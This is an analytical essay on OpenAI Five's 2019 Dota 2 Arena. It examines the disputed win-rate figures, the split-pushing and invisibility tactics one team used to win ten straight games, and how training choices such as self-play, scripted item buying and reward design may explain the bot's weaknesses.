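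Neither figure is quite fair. Berner and colleagues write that people often left games they were losing, and those games should count as losses for them, just as SG Esports' four surrenders in January do. But some teams left straight after a bad draft, before play had begun, and a few left for technical or personal reasons. We learn nothing from those games about how OpenAI Five played. The paper does not divide the 3,140 abandoned games by cause, so we can say only that a fair win rate lies between 99.0 and 99.4 percent.

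The abandoned games matter mostly because players learned less from them. OpenAI Five had been weakest in long games in 2018, and no team in the Arena beat it in under 26 minutes. Players who quit before then did not see how it handled a long game.

Many accounts also turn the 99.4 percent into a share of people. GamesBeat's headline does so, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) has OpenAI Five defeating 99.4 percent "of all challengers". Even the developers' paper, which gives the figure correctly elsewhere, speaks in one place of "99.4% of human players". WIN.gg went wrong in a different way and made the 42 lost games into 42 winning teams. The actual shares are these:

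| What is counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive games that OpenAI Five won | 7,215 of 7,257 | 99.4% |
| The same, without abandoned games | 4,075 of 4,117 | 99.0% |
| Teams that never beat it | 3,164 of 3,193 | 99.1% |
| Competitive players who never beat it | 14,904 of 15,019 | 99.2% |

The slip matters even though the numbers are close, because they are close only when most teams play very few games. If the most successful team had come back for another hundred games and won them all, the share of games OpenAI Five won would have dropped from 99.4 to 98.1 percent, while the shares of teams and players would not have changed. A count of teams does not distinguish a team that won once by luck from one that could win whenever it liked.

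The 99.4 percent win rate also excludes most of the games played in the Arena. OpenAI's closing tweet, which Engadget reproduced, lists 35,466 cooperative games, about five for every competitive one. In those games, people had heroes controlled by OpenAI Five as teammates, so the results don't show whether people could beat it. The published totals for players disagree. The tweet gives 30,937, while Berner and colleagues thank 39,356. WIN.gg reports 15,019 people in the competitive mode and 18,689 in the cooperative one, which matches the tweet if about 2,800 people played both, but is too few for the larger total even if nobody did. On WIN.gg's figures, at most about half the participants played the competitive mode.

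### The teams that won repeatedly

OpenAI had asked whether anyone could beat its system reliably. Only the teams that won repeatedly answer that question, and reports of their records conflict. Engadget reports that one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. GamesBeat reports that four teams won two in a row and three teams won three, and mentions one team with ten wins. WIN.gg reports that two teams had streaks of between three and ten wins.

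Of the three versions, only WIN.gg's is compatible with 29 winning teams and a total of 42 wins. If 29 teams won at least once, 13 wins are left after counting one for each team. The team with ten wins accounts for nine of these, which leaves four for the other 28 teams. Engadget's three other teams would need six. GamesBeat's figures would require one win too many, even if the team with ten is counted among both the three and the four.

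Player.One, however, counted 22 winning teams. That would leave 20 extra wins, enough for any of the streaks, but 22 teams of five could include at most 110 players, and GamesBeat counted 115 winners. One guess that would reconcile these counts is that some groups changed a member between games and were counted as the same team in one tally but as a new team in another. The figure of 29 is the better one to use because it comes from the developers' own later paper, though some of those 29 teams may have shared players.

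The reports largely agree that the most successful team won ten games, nearly a quarter of OpenAI Five's losses. Player.One and ONE Esports both call this a streak, so the wins were apparently consecutive. Player.One gives the leader's username, "ainodehna", but does not name the team. ONE Esports says the team used one consistent strategy, built on split-pushing and avoiding fights.

None of these reports gives the total number of games the team played, so its overall win rate is unknown. It may have lost many games or very few before it found its method, but either way luck is a poor explanation for the streak. A team with a 24 percent chance of winning each game, the average for teams that won at least once, would win a given run of ten games about once in 1.6 million attempts.

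## How the repeat winners played

Few people tried to explain how the team won ten games in a row. ONE Esports gave the fullest description, two paragraphs in its article, without saying whether the details came from the players, a replay or Reddit. Other outlets mostly reported the number of wins. Engadget called the team "presumably fantastic" but didn't explain how it played, and The Verge's *Feeble humans prove no match for OpenAI’s Dota 2 gods* does not mention the streak.

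Brockman gave a more general account to Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, and Sputnik's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 Video Game Bots Can Beat Top Players* (2019) repeated it. He said that people won by exploiting every weakness they could find, slowly building up resources and, above all, never taking a fair fight. At that point OpenAI Five had lost nine games to nine different teams, and nobody had beaten it twice in a row, so he was describing different games from the ones in the streak. In both accounts, the winners avoided even fights, which is also how professionals had beaten the system in 2018. That part is probably right, but ONE Esports is the only source for the details of the streak.

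### The ten-win method, step by step

ONE Esports reports that the team would take one of the three lanes and stay out of team fights. Team fights were what OpenAI Five did best. In a Reddit question-and-answer session during the Arena, the OpenAI Five developer FakePsyho wrote that an advance by all five heroes was far scarier from OpenAI Five than from humans because it coordinated so well in fights. OpenAI Five was also harder to ambush than people. Human players rely on a moment of surprise when they ambush, and nadipity, the member of the OpenAI Five team who opened the session, explained that the bots responded quickly more because they weren't surprised than because of pure reaction speed.

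A team that runs from fights denies the enemy the rewards of winning them, but it gives up its outermost towers, which have no backdoor protection, and much of the map with them. It then needs another way to stop the enemy's advance closer to its base.

Creep cutting left the bots without their creeps, and ONE Esports says they could not break through the backdoor protection without them. A human team might wait for the next wave and escort it to the tower, but ONE Esports does not describe what the bots did instead.

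Creep cutting also earns gold and experience for the player who holds up the attack, while the five attackers have to share whatever they find in one lane. Killing the bots' creeps in a lane they have left also lets the team's own wave advance unopposed and switch off the protection on the bots' buildings. This fits Brockman's remark about slowly building up resources.

The team used invisibility against ambushes, the usual counter to a lone split-pusher. According to ONE Esports, it also used invisibility to attack buildings and escape. Attacking ends most kinds of invisibility, so it helped mainly while a hero was approaching or leaving. If the bots had no way to reveal an invisible hero, their chase ended when the hero vanished. In a tweet that ONE Esports quoted, Brockman listed invisibility among the things OpenAI Five could still learn.

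Invisibility may also have made up for the apparent lack of highly mobile heroes, because a hero who can disappear has less need to outrun opponents. Before the Arena, a commenter in gwern's discussion of the OG match named split-pushing as the typical counter to the bots' early advance, but thought that the 17 heroes included none of the highly mobile ones it requires.

The team also bought items that do extra damage to buildings. ONE Esports does not name them, and the rules excluded some obvious candidates. Player.One reports that players could buy the components of Manta Style, Necronomicon and Helm of the Dominator, but not the recipes that complete them. Destroying a building faster gives the defenders less time to come back. Most teams would hesitate to buy these items because the same gold could make their heroes better fighters, but a team that has decided not to fight gives up much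 less by buying them.

The final step was to destroy the Ancient before the bots came back to defend it, which won the game even if the bots led in kills or gold. A human team will usually teleport home when its base is in danger, as Na'Vi tried to do in 2013. According to ONE Esports, OpenAI Five was not reactive enough to protect its Ancient, so the team could destroy it quickly once it was exposed.

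Wivyx, a spectator who took part in the Reddit session, had noticed something similar in games that humans won. The bots seemed to react only to what they could see. They did not appear to infer that missing enemies were planning an ambush, or that a hero who kept attacking the top lane would come back and could be trapped there. Susan Zhang of OpenAI replied that it was hard to relate how the system worked to human reasoning, and that it had learned to counter the strategies it developed during its own training. Wivyx could still be right about strategies the system had not developed.

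The team used these steps together, and no one is known to have repeated the method with a step left out, so it is unclear which ones the team needed. OG's first game against OpenAI Five comes closest to such a test. WIN.gg reports that OG's Topson played Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, while 7ckngMad cut creep waves with the hero Viper, in a line-up meant to exploit the bots' supposed weaknesses. The game was close until OpenAI Five began looking for team fights, which it consistently won. OG had used invisibility and creep cutting but still fought, and its player JerAx later called that a mistake. A single game by a different team is not conclusive, but it suggests that the other steps helped little unless the team also refused to fight.

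### An illustration of one game

The following game is invented, including all its times and scores. It combines the steps that ONE Esports lists with the rules of Dota 2.

For ten minutes the humans collect gold in the lanes and retreat whenever several bots appear together. In the twelfth minute all five bots gather in the middle lane and destroy the outermost tower, which nobody defends. By the twentieth minute the humans have lost the outermost tower in every lane and trail by 14 kills to 6. But they have survived the period in which JerAx found OpenAI Five strongest, and two of them now carry items that make them invisible.

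The bots advance on the next tower in the middle lane. One human slips behind them and kills two waves of the bots' creeps on their way to the front. Without those creeps, the tower stays protected and the bots barely damage it. Three bots turn around to catch that player, who becomes invisible and walks away. Meanwhile, two other humans follow their own creeps down the bottom lane, destroy the tower there and leave before any bots arrive.

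Both sides repeat this several times, and it sometimes goes badly for the humans. In the 29th minute the bots catch two of them crossing the river, kill both and take a tower before they respawn. But destroyed towers are never rebuilt, and by the 38th minute the humans have taken all three of the bots' towers in the bottom lane over several visits.

Three minutes later the five bots are standing in front of the humans' base, again without creeps. Four humans follow a creep wave down the open bottom lane and use their building-damage items to quickly destroy the two towers that guard the bots' Ancient. Two bots return and kill one of the attackers. The other three humans ignore the bots and keep hitting the Ancient, which falls in the 43rd minute with OpenAI Five ahead 31 kills to 17.

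The humans could have lost this game at almost any point. If the bots had caught the creep cutter on the first attempt, they would have had five heroes against four and a new creep wave heading for the tower. The plan requires all five players to judge correctly and repeatedly where the bots are and when to leave.

### Alpha Red and the other winners

Alpha Red's victory, the first of the weekend, may have looked quite different. The Thai professionals fought a good deal and finished with 34 kills to OpenAI Five's 24. Neither Sputnik nor ONE Esports describes their line-up or tactics. The simplest reading is that a very good team won a long and fairly ordinary game. They could also have picked off isolated heroes without ever facing all five, which would fit Brockman's comment about fair fights, since theirs was one of the nine wins he was talking about.

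The cheating allegations are hard to assess. ONE Esports mentions them in half a sentence that leaves unclear whether the human players were the accused or the accusers. Sputnik gives the same score and doesn't mention cheating. Whether or not anyone cheated, Alpha Red's win is not evidence for split-pushing.

Other winners seem to have fought even more. In a passage about the 42 human victories, Player.One gives 57 as the most kills by one team and adds that OpenAI Five reached 68. If both figures come from those games, at least one winning human team made 57 kills and so did not avoid fighting. OpenAI Five would also have lost at least one game despite making 68 kills, which suggests that it won many fights without winning the game.

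The full split-pushing method is therefore documented only for one team's ten wins. WIN.gg says two teams apparently worked out the best strategy, but not what it was or whether both used the same one. Brockman describes in general terms how nine more games were won. Nobody has published how humans won the other 23 of their 42 victories.

### Other weaknesses that players reported

Players and spectators noticed many other faults in OpenAI Five's play, but the sources connect only some of them to wins against it.

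| Reported weakness | Who reported it | Connection to wins in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to defend its Ancient | ONE Esports | Part of the ten-win method |
| Poor handling of invisible heroes | ONE Esports, Brockman | Part of the ten-win method |
| Attacks stalled without creeps | ONE Esports | Part of the ten-win method |
| Did not anticipate ambushes or repeated split-pushing | A spectator in nadipity's session | Seen in games that humans won, none of them identified |
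| Reliance on hand-written rules | Brockman | Exploited by early winners, no details given |
| Walked into Shrapnel, blocked by Fissure | A commenter in nadipity's session | None reported |
| Wasted wards | Players and developers in nadipity's session | None reported |
| Weak at collecting gold | WIN.gg | None reported; blamed for the 2018 losses |

The hero Sniper's Shrapnel ability damages enemies in a patch of ground. RogueCarpet, a commenter in the Reddit session, said that the bots would step into it, take damage and only then walk away, because their data did not show where it was. The bots also discovered Earthshaker's Fissure only when they failed to walk through it. Zhang agreed and said the developers had inevitably missed some observations. Humans had used this blind spot to trap heroes in 2018, and it was therefore still there in 2019.

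Anyone could pick Sniper or Earthshaker, and using these abilities takes little skill. If either hero had been enough to beat OpenAI Five, humans would surely have won more than 42 games. The abilities may have helped a strong team win or escape a skirmish, but that is a guess.

The bots' warding was odder. When a player asked why they put four wards in the same spot, Zhang theorized that they were emptying item slots to make room for something more valuable. FakePsyho called warding a mystery and was fairly sure that it had been better at the Benchmark in August 2018. Wasted wards leave more of the map dark, which should help a lone hero reach an undefended tower. Irpan reported that N0tail had also pointed to the way the bots played around vision. Poor warding may therefore have helped the split-pushers win, though no account of a win mentions it.

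WIN.gg listed collecting gold among the things OpenAI Five struggled with in its long defeats of 2018, before the Arena. Players get gold from a creep mainly by landing the final blow, called a last hit. No evidence connects poor last-hitting to a human win in the Arena.

The developers also volunteered a few of the bots' faults. FakePsyho thought the bots might be attacking the wrong barracks first. nadipity said test teams had seen OpenAI Five put too much effort into one of Radiant's outer towers when it played as Dire. Most of the humans' wins came as Radiant, the side that faced this habit, but Radiant has an advantage anyway. Zhang put OpenAI Five's own win rate about five percentage points higher as Radiant.

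### How players pooled their findings

The players treated the Arena as a shared project. Besides their Discord servers, they had a Reddit thread that collected live updates and lessons on how to beat OpenAI Five. The Swedish player Niklas "Wagamama" Högström explained why they could expect to succeed. The bots were locked, he said, according to Vice: "They are not learning, but we humans are. We will win." (Sputnik attributes the second part to another player.)

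Information from OpenAI helped the repeat winners. In the Reddit session, the developer dfarhi confirmed that the public was playing against a frozen copy of the network, exported a few days earlier. OpenAI would probably not replace it during the weekend, since a newer copy would be barely different and any change carried technical risk. Players could therefore expect a trick to still work the next day. They also learned that hand-written rules decided when the bots bought wards, so they knew some of the places to look for tricks. WIN.gg reported that teams repeated whatever had worked best for them.

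This knowledge seems to have spread less widely than one might expect. Humans won three of the first 1,000 games and six of the next 932, a win rate of about 0.6 percent over those 932 games. Their win rate over the remaining 5,325 games was also 0.6 percent. At least nine of the ten wins in the streak came in these later games, because nobody had yet won twice in a row when Brockman spoke to Motherboard. Excluding those nine wins, the rate for everyone else was about 0.4 percent, slightly lower than in the first 1,932 games.

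One team became very good at beating OpenAI Five while the average challenger did not improve. The shared advice may still have helped. The strongest and keenest teams may have played first and more casual ones later in the weekend, which would hide any improvement. Abandoned games also count as losses here, whatever the reason. The ten-win team may also have built its method from other people's discoveries, although there is no source for this.

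### How much skill the method needed

One team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row, though no report identifies it as professional. The professional teams Lithium, SG Esports, Alliance and OG had lost every game they played against the system. They had far fewer attempts to learn from, and most of them faced earlier versions. Even so, a gap this large is good evidence that the way the ten-win team played mattered a great deal, beyond how talented its members were.

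It is less clear whether an ordinary team could have copied the strategy. Any team can choose a hero who turns invisible and buy items that damage buildings, but avoiding five well-coordinated opponents for forty minutes takes special ability, more in judgement and communication than in fast hands.

The winners were strong players, though not necessarily all elite. According to ratings reported by GamesBeat, 63 percent of the 115 winners were in the Immortal rank, which leaves about 40 below it. The 29 winning teams of five had 145 places, so some people must have played on more than one. Experienced players may have carried what they knew from one team to the next, or friends may only have swapped places between games.

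The winners may have had high ratings because the method required great skill, or because strong players were the ones who stayed long enough to learn it. Challengers averaged little more than two games per team, and many had probably never read a thread about creep cutting. If the streak came late on Sunday, others also had very little time to copy the method.

Telling these explanations apart would require win rates for teams of different ratings, ideally after all of them had read the same instructions. When someone in the Reddit session asked how win rates varied with a team's rating, FakePsyho replied that OpenAI had no data beyond what was public. Brockman had wondered whether people would find exploits that let even low-ranked teams win. No report describes a low-ranked team doing so, or even trying the ten-win method.

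## What the training records say about the weaknesses

Berner and colleagues report the 42 games that OpenAI Five lost in the Arena but do not analyse them. They do describe its training in detail, and the developers who answered questions in nadipity's Reddit session added details missing from the paper. These records suggest four possible reasons the split-pushing method worked. Self-play may rarely have produced opponents who played that way. The network may have lacked inputs it needed. The hand-written rules could not adapt to an opponent. The rewards in training may have favoured another style of play.

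OpenAI documented each of these features of the training, but we can only infer that any of them caused a particular defeat. Some of these inferences are much better supported than others.

### Opponents that self-play rarely produced

OpenAI Five played 80 percent of its training games against its current self and 20 percent against earlier versions. The games against earlier versions were meant to prevent "strategy collapse". A system that only has to beat its most recent self can win with a few strategies and forget how to deal with the rest. It may also cycle through the same strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock to beat scissors.

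The developers did not pick earlier versions evenly. Each version i had a score q_i, and its chance of selection, p_i, was proportional to e^(q_i). A new version joined the list every ten iterations, or roughly every ten minutes, with a score equal to the highest already there. When the current version beat an earlier one, the earlier one's score changed by this rule, in which N is the number of versions on the list:

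q_i ← q_i − 0.01 / (N × p_i)

When the earlier version won, its score stayed the same. If the list holds 1,000 versions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected, a defeat lowers a version's score by 0.01 and makes it about 1 percent less likely to be selected. Dividing by p_i, the version's chance of being selected, makes up for rarely selected versions having few chances to lose.

The rule keeps dangerous opponents in training. If an earlier version of OpenAI Five had been good at split-pushing and the current version kept losing to it, the earlier version would have stayed near the top of the list. But the only opponents available were the system's own past versions, and these strongly favored fighting as a group.

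Before June 2018, the developers noticed that all five bots tended to gather in one lane and fight whoever came. Berner and colleagues call this a local minimum, meaning that small changes to the strategy make results worse even though a large change would improve them. The group earned more in the short run but gave up the gold and experience in the other two lanes. If both teams play this way, neither learns how an opponent could exploit the two empty lanes.

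OpenAI tried to fix this by assigning each hero to randomly chosen lanes at the start of a training game and, until a random point in the game, penalizing heroes that left them. A hero lost 0.15 points for each second outside its assigned lanes and one point for dying, so seven seconds outside them lost it more points than a death. But when the developers compared training with and without these assignments, they found little difference.

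That comparison is less relevant to split-pushing than it seems. The developers rated their systems on games against a fixed pool of 83 reference opponents, mostly earlier versions of OpenAI Five. If none of those opponents split-pushed well, learning to stop split-pushers would not have raised a system's rating.

Berner and colleagues write that later versions of OpenAI Five avoided fights when they were behind and collected resources instead. Because the system trained through self-play, it must have played many games against a losing side that avoided fights. The developer FakePsyho also said that its strategies were far more varied than a five-hero push. But self-play probably did not include a team that avoided fights from the start, even when the game was level, and spent the time destroying buildings.

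Invisibility is a similar case. AFK Gaming (2018) reported in July that OpenAI was lifting its ban on invisibility, less than three weeks after the ten-month training run began. Riki, who can turn invisible, was in the hero pool that OpenAI announced that month and stayed in it. With line-ups drawn at random from 17 heroes, Riki would be on the opposing team in 5 games out of 17, or 29 percent. OpenAI Five therefore had a great deal of practice against him. But that practice was against its own way of playing Riki, which Berner and colleagues say was very different from how humans played him.

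OpenAI also randomly changed the shopping lists, drawing on what people usually buy. This exposed the system to unfamiliar items, but not to a team that had bought them as part of a plan, and items that people rarely buy for a hero would rarely have appeared. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that a team with randomly chosen items is likely to be weaker than one with the standard list.

FakePsyho said that playing only against itself also made OpenAI Five greatly underestimate how well a five-hero push would work against humans, because its usual opponents were so good at stopping one. This made it too cautious about pushing. A similar error could have led it to underestimate a lone hero in a far lane, though no developer said so.

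OpenAI's earlier one-against-one bot offers some support for this explanation. Its first version, in March 2017, could beat other bots but became confused against humans. It began beating humans after OpenAI randomized the units' health, speed and starting level during training. Later, when a test player kept beating the bot, OpenAI increased the randomization and the player started to lose. More varied training games can evidently prepare a bot for some human tricks without including any human play, though visitors to The International still found several that worked.

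Self-play is the best supported of the four explanations, but nobody has published how often split-pushing occurred in the training games. That is the most important number, and OpenAI could have counted it. A stronger test would continue training two copies of the Arena version, one with ordinary self-play and the other with some games against opponents trained to destroy buildings and avoid fights, much as DeepMind trained specialized opponents for its StarCraft system AlphaStar. The ten-win team would then play both copies without knowing which was which.

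Adding the Arena games to the training data would not have been enough to fix the weaknesses. The developer dfarhi said that human games would have too little influence among the millions of games between bots. According to GamesBeat, all of OpenAI Five's play against humans in the Arena amounted to about twelve minutes of self-play.

### What the network could see

In the Reddit session, Susan Zhang of OpenAI agreed with a commenter, RogueCarpet, that the bots could not see where Sniper's Shrapnel was. This conflicts with the list of inputs that Berner and colleagues published, which includes an eight-by-eight grid of the ground around each hero, with two numbers in each square for active area spells. Berner and colleagues also record that OpenAI improved its inputs for area effects on 23 January 2019, almost three months before the Arena.

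RogueCarpet may have been relying on old information. In June 2018 OpenAI wrote that the bots' inputs had lacked Shrapnel until recently, and that the bots had learned to walk out of it but not to avoid it. RogueCarpet gave almost the same description ten months later. Zhang replied with a "+1" and a general remark about observations the team had missed, but this does not necessarily mean that Shrapnel was still missing.

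Another possibility is that the network had the input but made little use of it. OpenAI added new inputs to the existing network with a connection strength of zero, so that its play would not change at first, and relied on further training to strengthen the connections. The connection for an input that rarely affects who wins might stay weak for a long time.

The evidence of a weakness is clearer for Fissure, an Earthshaker spell that creates a wall. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the network had trouble with the spell's geometry, which made Earthshaker weaker than other heroes in the training games. The inputs included a grid of passable and impassable ground near each hero, but Berner and colleagues do not specify whether Fissure's wall appeared on it.

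Neither spell is known to have played a part in the ten-win method, however. The inputs needed to stop split-pushing matter more there, and the network seems to have had most of them. Its inputs included whether each enemy hero was in sight, how long ago the hero was last seen, and the hero's last known position. They also included a coarse map of the whole playing area, with the number of creeps on each side in every square. In December 2018 OpenAI added inputs for temporary effects on units other than heroes, which may have included backdoor protection on buildings.

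At every step, the network also received the current health of its own buildings and their health over the previous two seconds. When humans attacked the Ancient, the network's input therefore showed it losing health, even if every attacker was invisible. If the bots stayed where they were, the cause was probably what the policy had learned to do with this information rather than a missing input.

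The bots' inputs still had gaps. Jonathan Raiman of OpenAI said that the network received details for only a limited number of units, which on a crowded map covered only those closest to its heroes. According to nadipity, the developers sometimes took a long time to realize that they were holding the bots back, for instance by not letting them see and attack a missile fired by the hero Gyrocopter. Such mistakes make it plausible that other inputs were missing without anyone noticing.

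The design of the network's outputs was at least one cause of the bots' poor warding. In August 2018 OpenAI explained that the network had originally used the same output to choose where to walk and where to place a ward. The bots often dropped wards in the direction they were already going, and OpenAI suspected that the output had mostly learned about walking. OpenAI split the output in two, but players were still complaining about wasted wards in April 2019. Either the fix did not work very well or the suspected cause was only part of the problem.

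OpenAI could test the input explanation without new training, using its saved network and recordings of the lost games. For Shrapnel, it could check whether the area-effect inputs change when the spell lands, and whether altering them by hand changes where the heroes walk. For the Ancient, it could check how the network's running estimate of its chance of winning changed. If the estimate stayed high while the building was falling, the network had not detected the danger. If the estimate dropped and the heroes still did not return to their base, the network had detected the danger but never learned a good response.

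### Fixed shopping lists and invisible heroes

After the defeats of August 2018, OpenAI wrote that it needed to remove the last of the scripted logic. That December it gave the network control over buybacks, but in April 2019 hand-written rules still chose which items the bots bought. Michael Petrov, one of the developers, said the bots had some influence on which item list they followed in a given game, while FakePsyho called the lists fixed.

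The developers gave different reasons for keeping the rules. FakePsyho said that experiments with learned item choice were promising but that the team ran out of time before the OG match. Zhang said the network had learned to move items between a hero's active slots and its backpack about as well as the script did. The team removed that ability because training had become unstable and they suspected the newest actions were the cause. Berner and colleagues later wrote that they saw no reason to remove the remaining scripts once the system was superhuman, though they believed it could have played better without the scripts.

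According to their paper, the script kept each hero stocked with a certain set of consumables, which are items that disappear when used, but stopped buying them "after a certain time in the game". Of the three items that reveal invisible heroes, sentry wards and dust are consumables and the gem is not. Humans mostly won long games. If the script had stopped buying sentry wards and dust by the later stages, the bots might have had no way to reveal an invisible hero away from their towers.

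The published evidence does not establish this. Berner and colleagues do not name the consumables, say when the script stopped, or publish the shopping lists, which might have included a gem. The network received the number of gems available in the shop, which suggests that the developers thought gems mattered but does not show that a bot ever bought one.

Among these sources, only a reader's comment under Dotabuff's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI* (2019) mentions the bots buying such items. The reader, who had watched the two OG games, wrote that the bots bought a ward or dust whenever they needed one, and that Riki gave them some trouble early on but got few kills because the bots were hardly ever alone. If the comment is right, the bots had dust at least some of the time. The reader is probably wrong about why they bought it, though, because nadipity explained that the network did not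 choose when to buy consumables.

The bots also had trouble with invisibility in games that ended early. PC Gamer described humans using it to escape from them at the August 2018 Benchmark, in a game that lasted under 25 minutes. Those bots were a much earlier version, but the game suggests that the trouble did not come only from the bots halting purchases late in a game.

The bots' style may have hidden this weakness in most games. Five heroes who move together and attack early give an invisible opponent few chances to catch one alone. But moving together does not protect against an opponent who goes to an empty lane to damage a tower, as the ten-win team did.

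In a tweet that ONE Esports quoted, Greg Brockman called the scripted components "a clear weakness that won't change with training", though he also described them as just a handicap. He said invisibility was something the system could still learn.

The distinction is sound, but the bots' weakness against invisible heroes falls on both sides of it. Training could teach them to use dust at the right moment, stay near a tower, or send someone home when an invisible hero had been missing for a while. It could not teach them to buy dust if the script that bought their items did not. How much of the weakness training could fix depends on which items the bots were carrying.

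Recordings of the ten wins would quickly show whether the bots lacked detection items, since anyone could count how many they held at each minute. To find out whether the shopping script caused losses, OpenAI could leave the network frozen, change only the shopping rules so that the bots always have sentry wards and dust, and have the same human team play again. If the bots did much better, the script was the problem, but if they carried the items and didn't use them, the policy was.

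### Rewards and the planning horizon

A win comes once per game, long after most of the decisions that led to it. To make learning easier, OpenAI also rewarded the heroes for things that usually help a team win. Berner and colleagues chose these rewards at the start of the project from their own knowledge of Dota and made only minor changes later. This table lists the main rewards, with their values at two later points in a game.

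| Event | Who receives it | Basic weight | At 20 minutes | At 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | Each hero on the team | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Destroying barracks | Each hero on the team | 6 | 2.16 | 0.78 |
| Destroying the innermost tower of a lane | Each hero on the team | 4.5 | 1.62 | 0.58 |
| Destroying an outermost tower | Each hero on the team | 2.25 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Removing all of the Ancient's health | Each hero on the team | 5 | 1.80 | 0.65 |
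| Taking Roshan's revival item | Each hero on the team | 5 | 1.80 | 0.65 |
| Gaining 100 gold | One hero | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Dying | One hero | −1 | −0.36 | −0.13 |

The reward values fall because OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6^(t/10), where t is the number of minutes since the game began. At 40 minutes the factor is 0.6^4, or about 13 percent. Heroes are much more powerful late in a game and collect rewards much faster, so without this correction the training would have concentrated on the late game.

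These weights do not obviously favour fights over buildings. Suppose a hero makes a kill worth 300 gold and 300 experience. The gold brings 1.8 points and the experience 0.6, but OpenAI subtracted 0.6 for each kill because the gold and experience already brought so much reward. By the end of training the five heroes shared all individual rewards equally, so each got 0.36 of the remaining 1.8 points. OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's average reward, which the victim's death lowered by 0.2, so each hero on the killer's team gained 0.56 in total, or nearly 1 if the damage leading up to the kill counts too. The second tower in a lane has a basic weight of 3 for each hero, as much as three to five such kills. Because of the same subtraction, the bots lost points whenever a split-pusher took one of their towers.

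The reward weights may have encouraged the odd habit of pursuing Roshan. The revival item Roshan drops was worth as much as a win, and slightly more than the 4.5 points for two outermost towers. If the same weights applied in August 2018, killing Roshan while losing two such towers, as OpenAI Five may have done against the Chinese team, produced a small net gain in reward.

How far ahead the system looked matters too. In training, a reward counted for less the further in the future it was. OpenAI multiplied it by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. The developers summarized the effect as a horizon:

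H = T / (1 − γ)

Here T is the length of one step, 0.133 seconds. A reward one horizon in the future counts for about 37 percent of its full value. OpenAI lengthened the horizon from 60 seconds early in training to 840 seconds (14 minutes), where γ is about 0.99984.

Even with the longest horizon, a distant win was heavily discounted. Five minutes into a 45-minute game, the win is 40 minutes away and contributes only about 0.29 of its 5 points. Destroying an outermost tower at that moment contributes 1.74 points, six times as much. Early in a game, then, the rewards encouraged the bots to take whatever was available soon, which fits their fast, aggressive style.

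Late in the game this reverses. At the 35-minute mark, with the end eight minutes away, the win is worth about 2.8 points and an innermost tower 0.75. The bots failed to protect their Ancient at the stage when the rewards most clearly favoured protecting it, so the failure probably didn't happen because the rewards for kills and gold outweighed the loss of the game.

A short horizon could still have hurt the system by keeping it from learning slow plans. Berner and colleagues took a skilled version with a horizon of three minutes and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate improved up to the longest horizons they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, though the gains became smaller. Raiman said the bots committed to particular towers 60 to 90 seconds ahead. They may have planned further, because he was relying on predictions that the developers had trained with a horizon of only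 two minutes.

Training missed at least one change that made the network win more often. While investigating another problem, a developer replaced 128 of the network's learned numbers with zeros, and the altered network beat the original in about 55 percent of games. Berner and colleagues believe training missed this change because it left the total of the rewards other than winning roughly the same. A habit that lost games to split-pushers could have survived for the same reason, although nobody has shown that one did.

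The account of the first OG game also describes what looks like the weakness players complained about. All five bots were attacking a tower in the middle lane when a few of OG's heroes appeared, and most of the bots chased them a fair distance from the tower. The tower fell anyway, so the chase may have been good play.

The closest thing to a test of the reward explanation is a small experiment. The developers removed every reward except the one for winning or losing and gave the system a horizon of an hour. It learned much more slowly but became clearly better than a bot with hand-written rules. It was weak at the start of games but coordinated its fights well near the end, so a preference for group fights can develop without any reward for kills or gold. But the system was far below OpenAI Five's level, and a stronger one might have learned to win more with other plans.

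Berner and colleagues thought the rewards probably influenced OpenAI Five's style. To test whether the rewards also made it vulnerable, researchers could continue training one copy of the Arena version with the usual rewards and another with a reward only for winning, then compare both against the same split-pushing team. Starting from a skilled system would avoid most of the slow early learning.

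### Rerun, the version that beat OpenAI Five

After the Arena, OpenAI trained a new system from scratch, which it called Rerun. OpenAI Five had learned through ten months of changes to the game, the inputs and the network itself. The developers wanted to measure how much time and computation they had saved by adapting the existing network after each change instead of starting again. Rerun had the final game version, inputs and network design from the first day. Training began on 18 May 2019 and took two months. (The paper gives the end date once as 12 June and once as 12 July, and only July fits.)

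Rerun needed about 20 percent of the computation that OpenAI Five had used by the OG match, and it won over 98 percent of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. The developers stopped training there because they had only wanted to confirm their results, but they expected that Rerun would have kept improving.

OpenAI Five was therefore far from the best that its training method could produce. It had levelled off below what training from scratch could reach, probably because of its complicated history. Rerun reached that higher level with a six-minute horizon, so OpenAI Five's 14-minute horizon was not necessary for it.

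Rerun's 98 percent win rate against OpenAI Five is stronger evidence of exploitability, in the strict sense, than anything that happened in the Arena. But Rerun was a better player of the same general kind, not one trained to find OpenAI Five's weaknesses, and a human team could not simply copy what it did.

The result is much weaker evidence of how Rerun would have done against human split-pushers. Rerun also learned through self-play, with the final code and presumably the same scripts and rewards. It was compared against OpenAI Five, which is not known to have avoided fights and destroyed buildings as the ten-win team did. Rerun could have won 98 percent of those games and still lost to the ten-win team's method. By OpenAI's count, the version that faced OG had also beaten the August 2018 version almost every time, but days after the OG match, the ten-win team beat the newer version repeatedly.

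There is no record of a human team playing Rerun, though a series between Rerun and the ten-win team would have been very informative. If the team's method had failed against Rerun, the weakness would probably have come from OpenAI Five's long and messy training history, or from too little skill in general. If the method had still worked, a more likely cause would have been something the two systems shared, such as self-play or the shopping script.

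## What a 99.4 percent win rate can and cannot show

OpenAI concluded from the Arena's published results that it could build systems that are hard to beat by trickery, while a prominent critic thought the same results showed that OpenAI Five was brittle.

### Brockman's reading and Chollet's

Greg Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found an easy exploit, even with "the entire Internet trying to break it". He reasoned that if there had been one, somebody would probably have found it and others would have copied it. He concluded that OpenAI could be more confident that its future systems "will be able to be made robust and hard to subvert".

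The last step is the weakest, partly because harder exploits may remain and partly because a Dota 2 bot meets only opponents who have to follow the rules of one game. A system deployed elsewhere may face opponents who don't. Still, Brockman chose his words carefully. He spoke of more confidence, and said that future systems could be made robust, not that OpenAI Five was robust.

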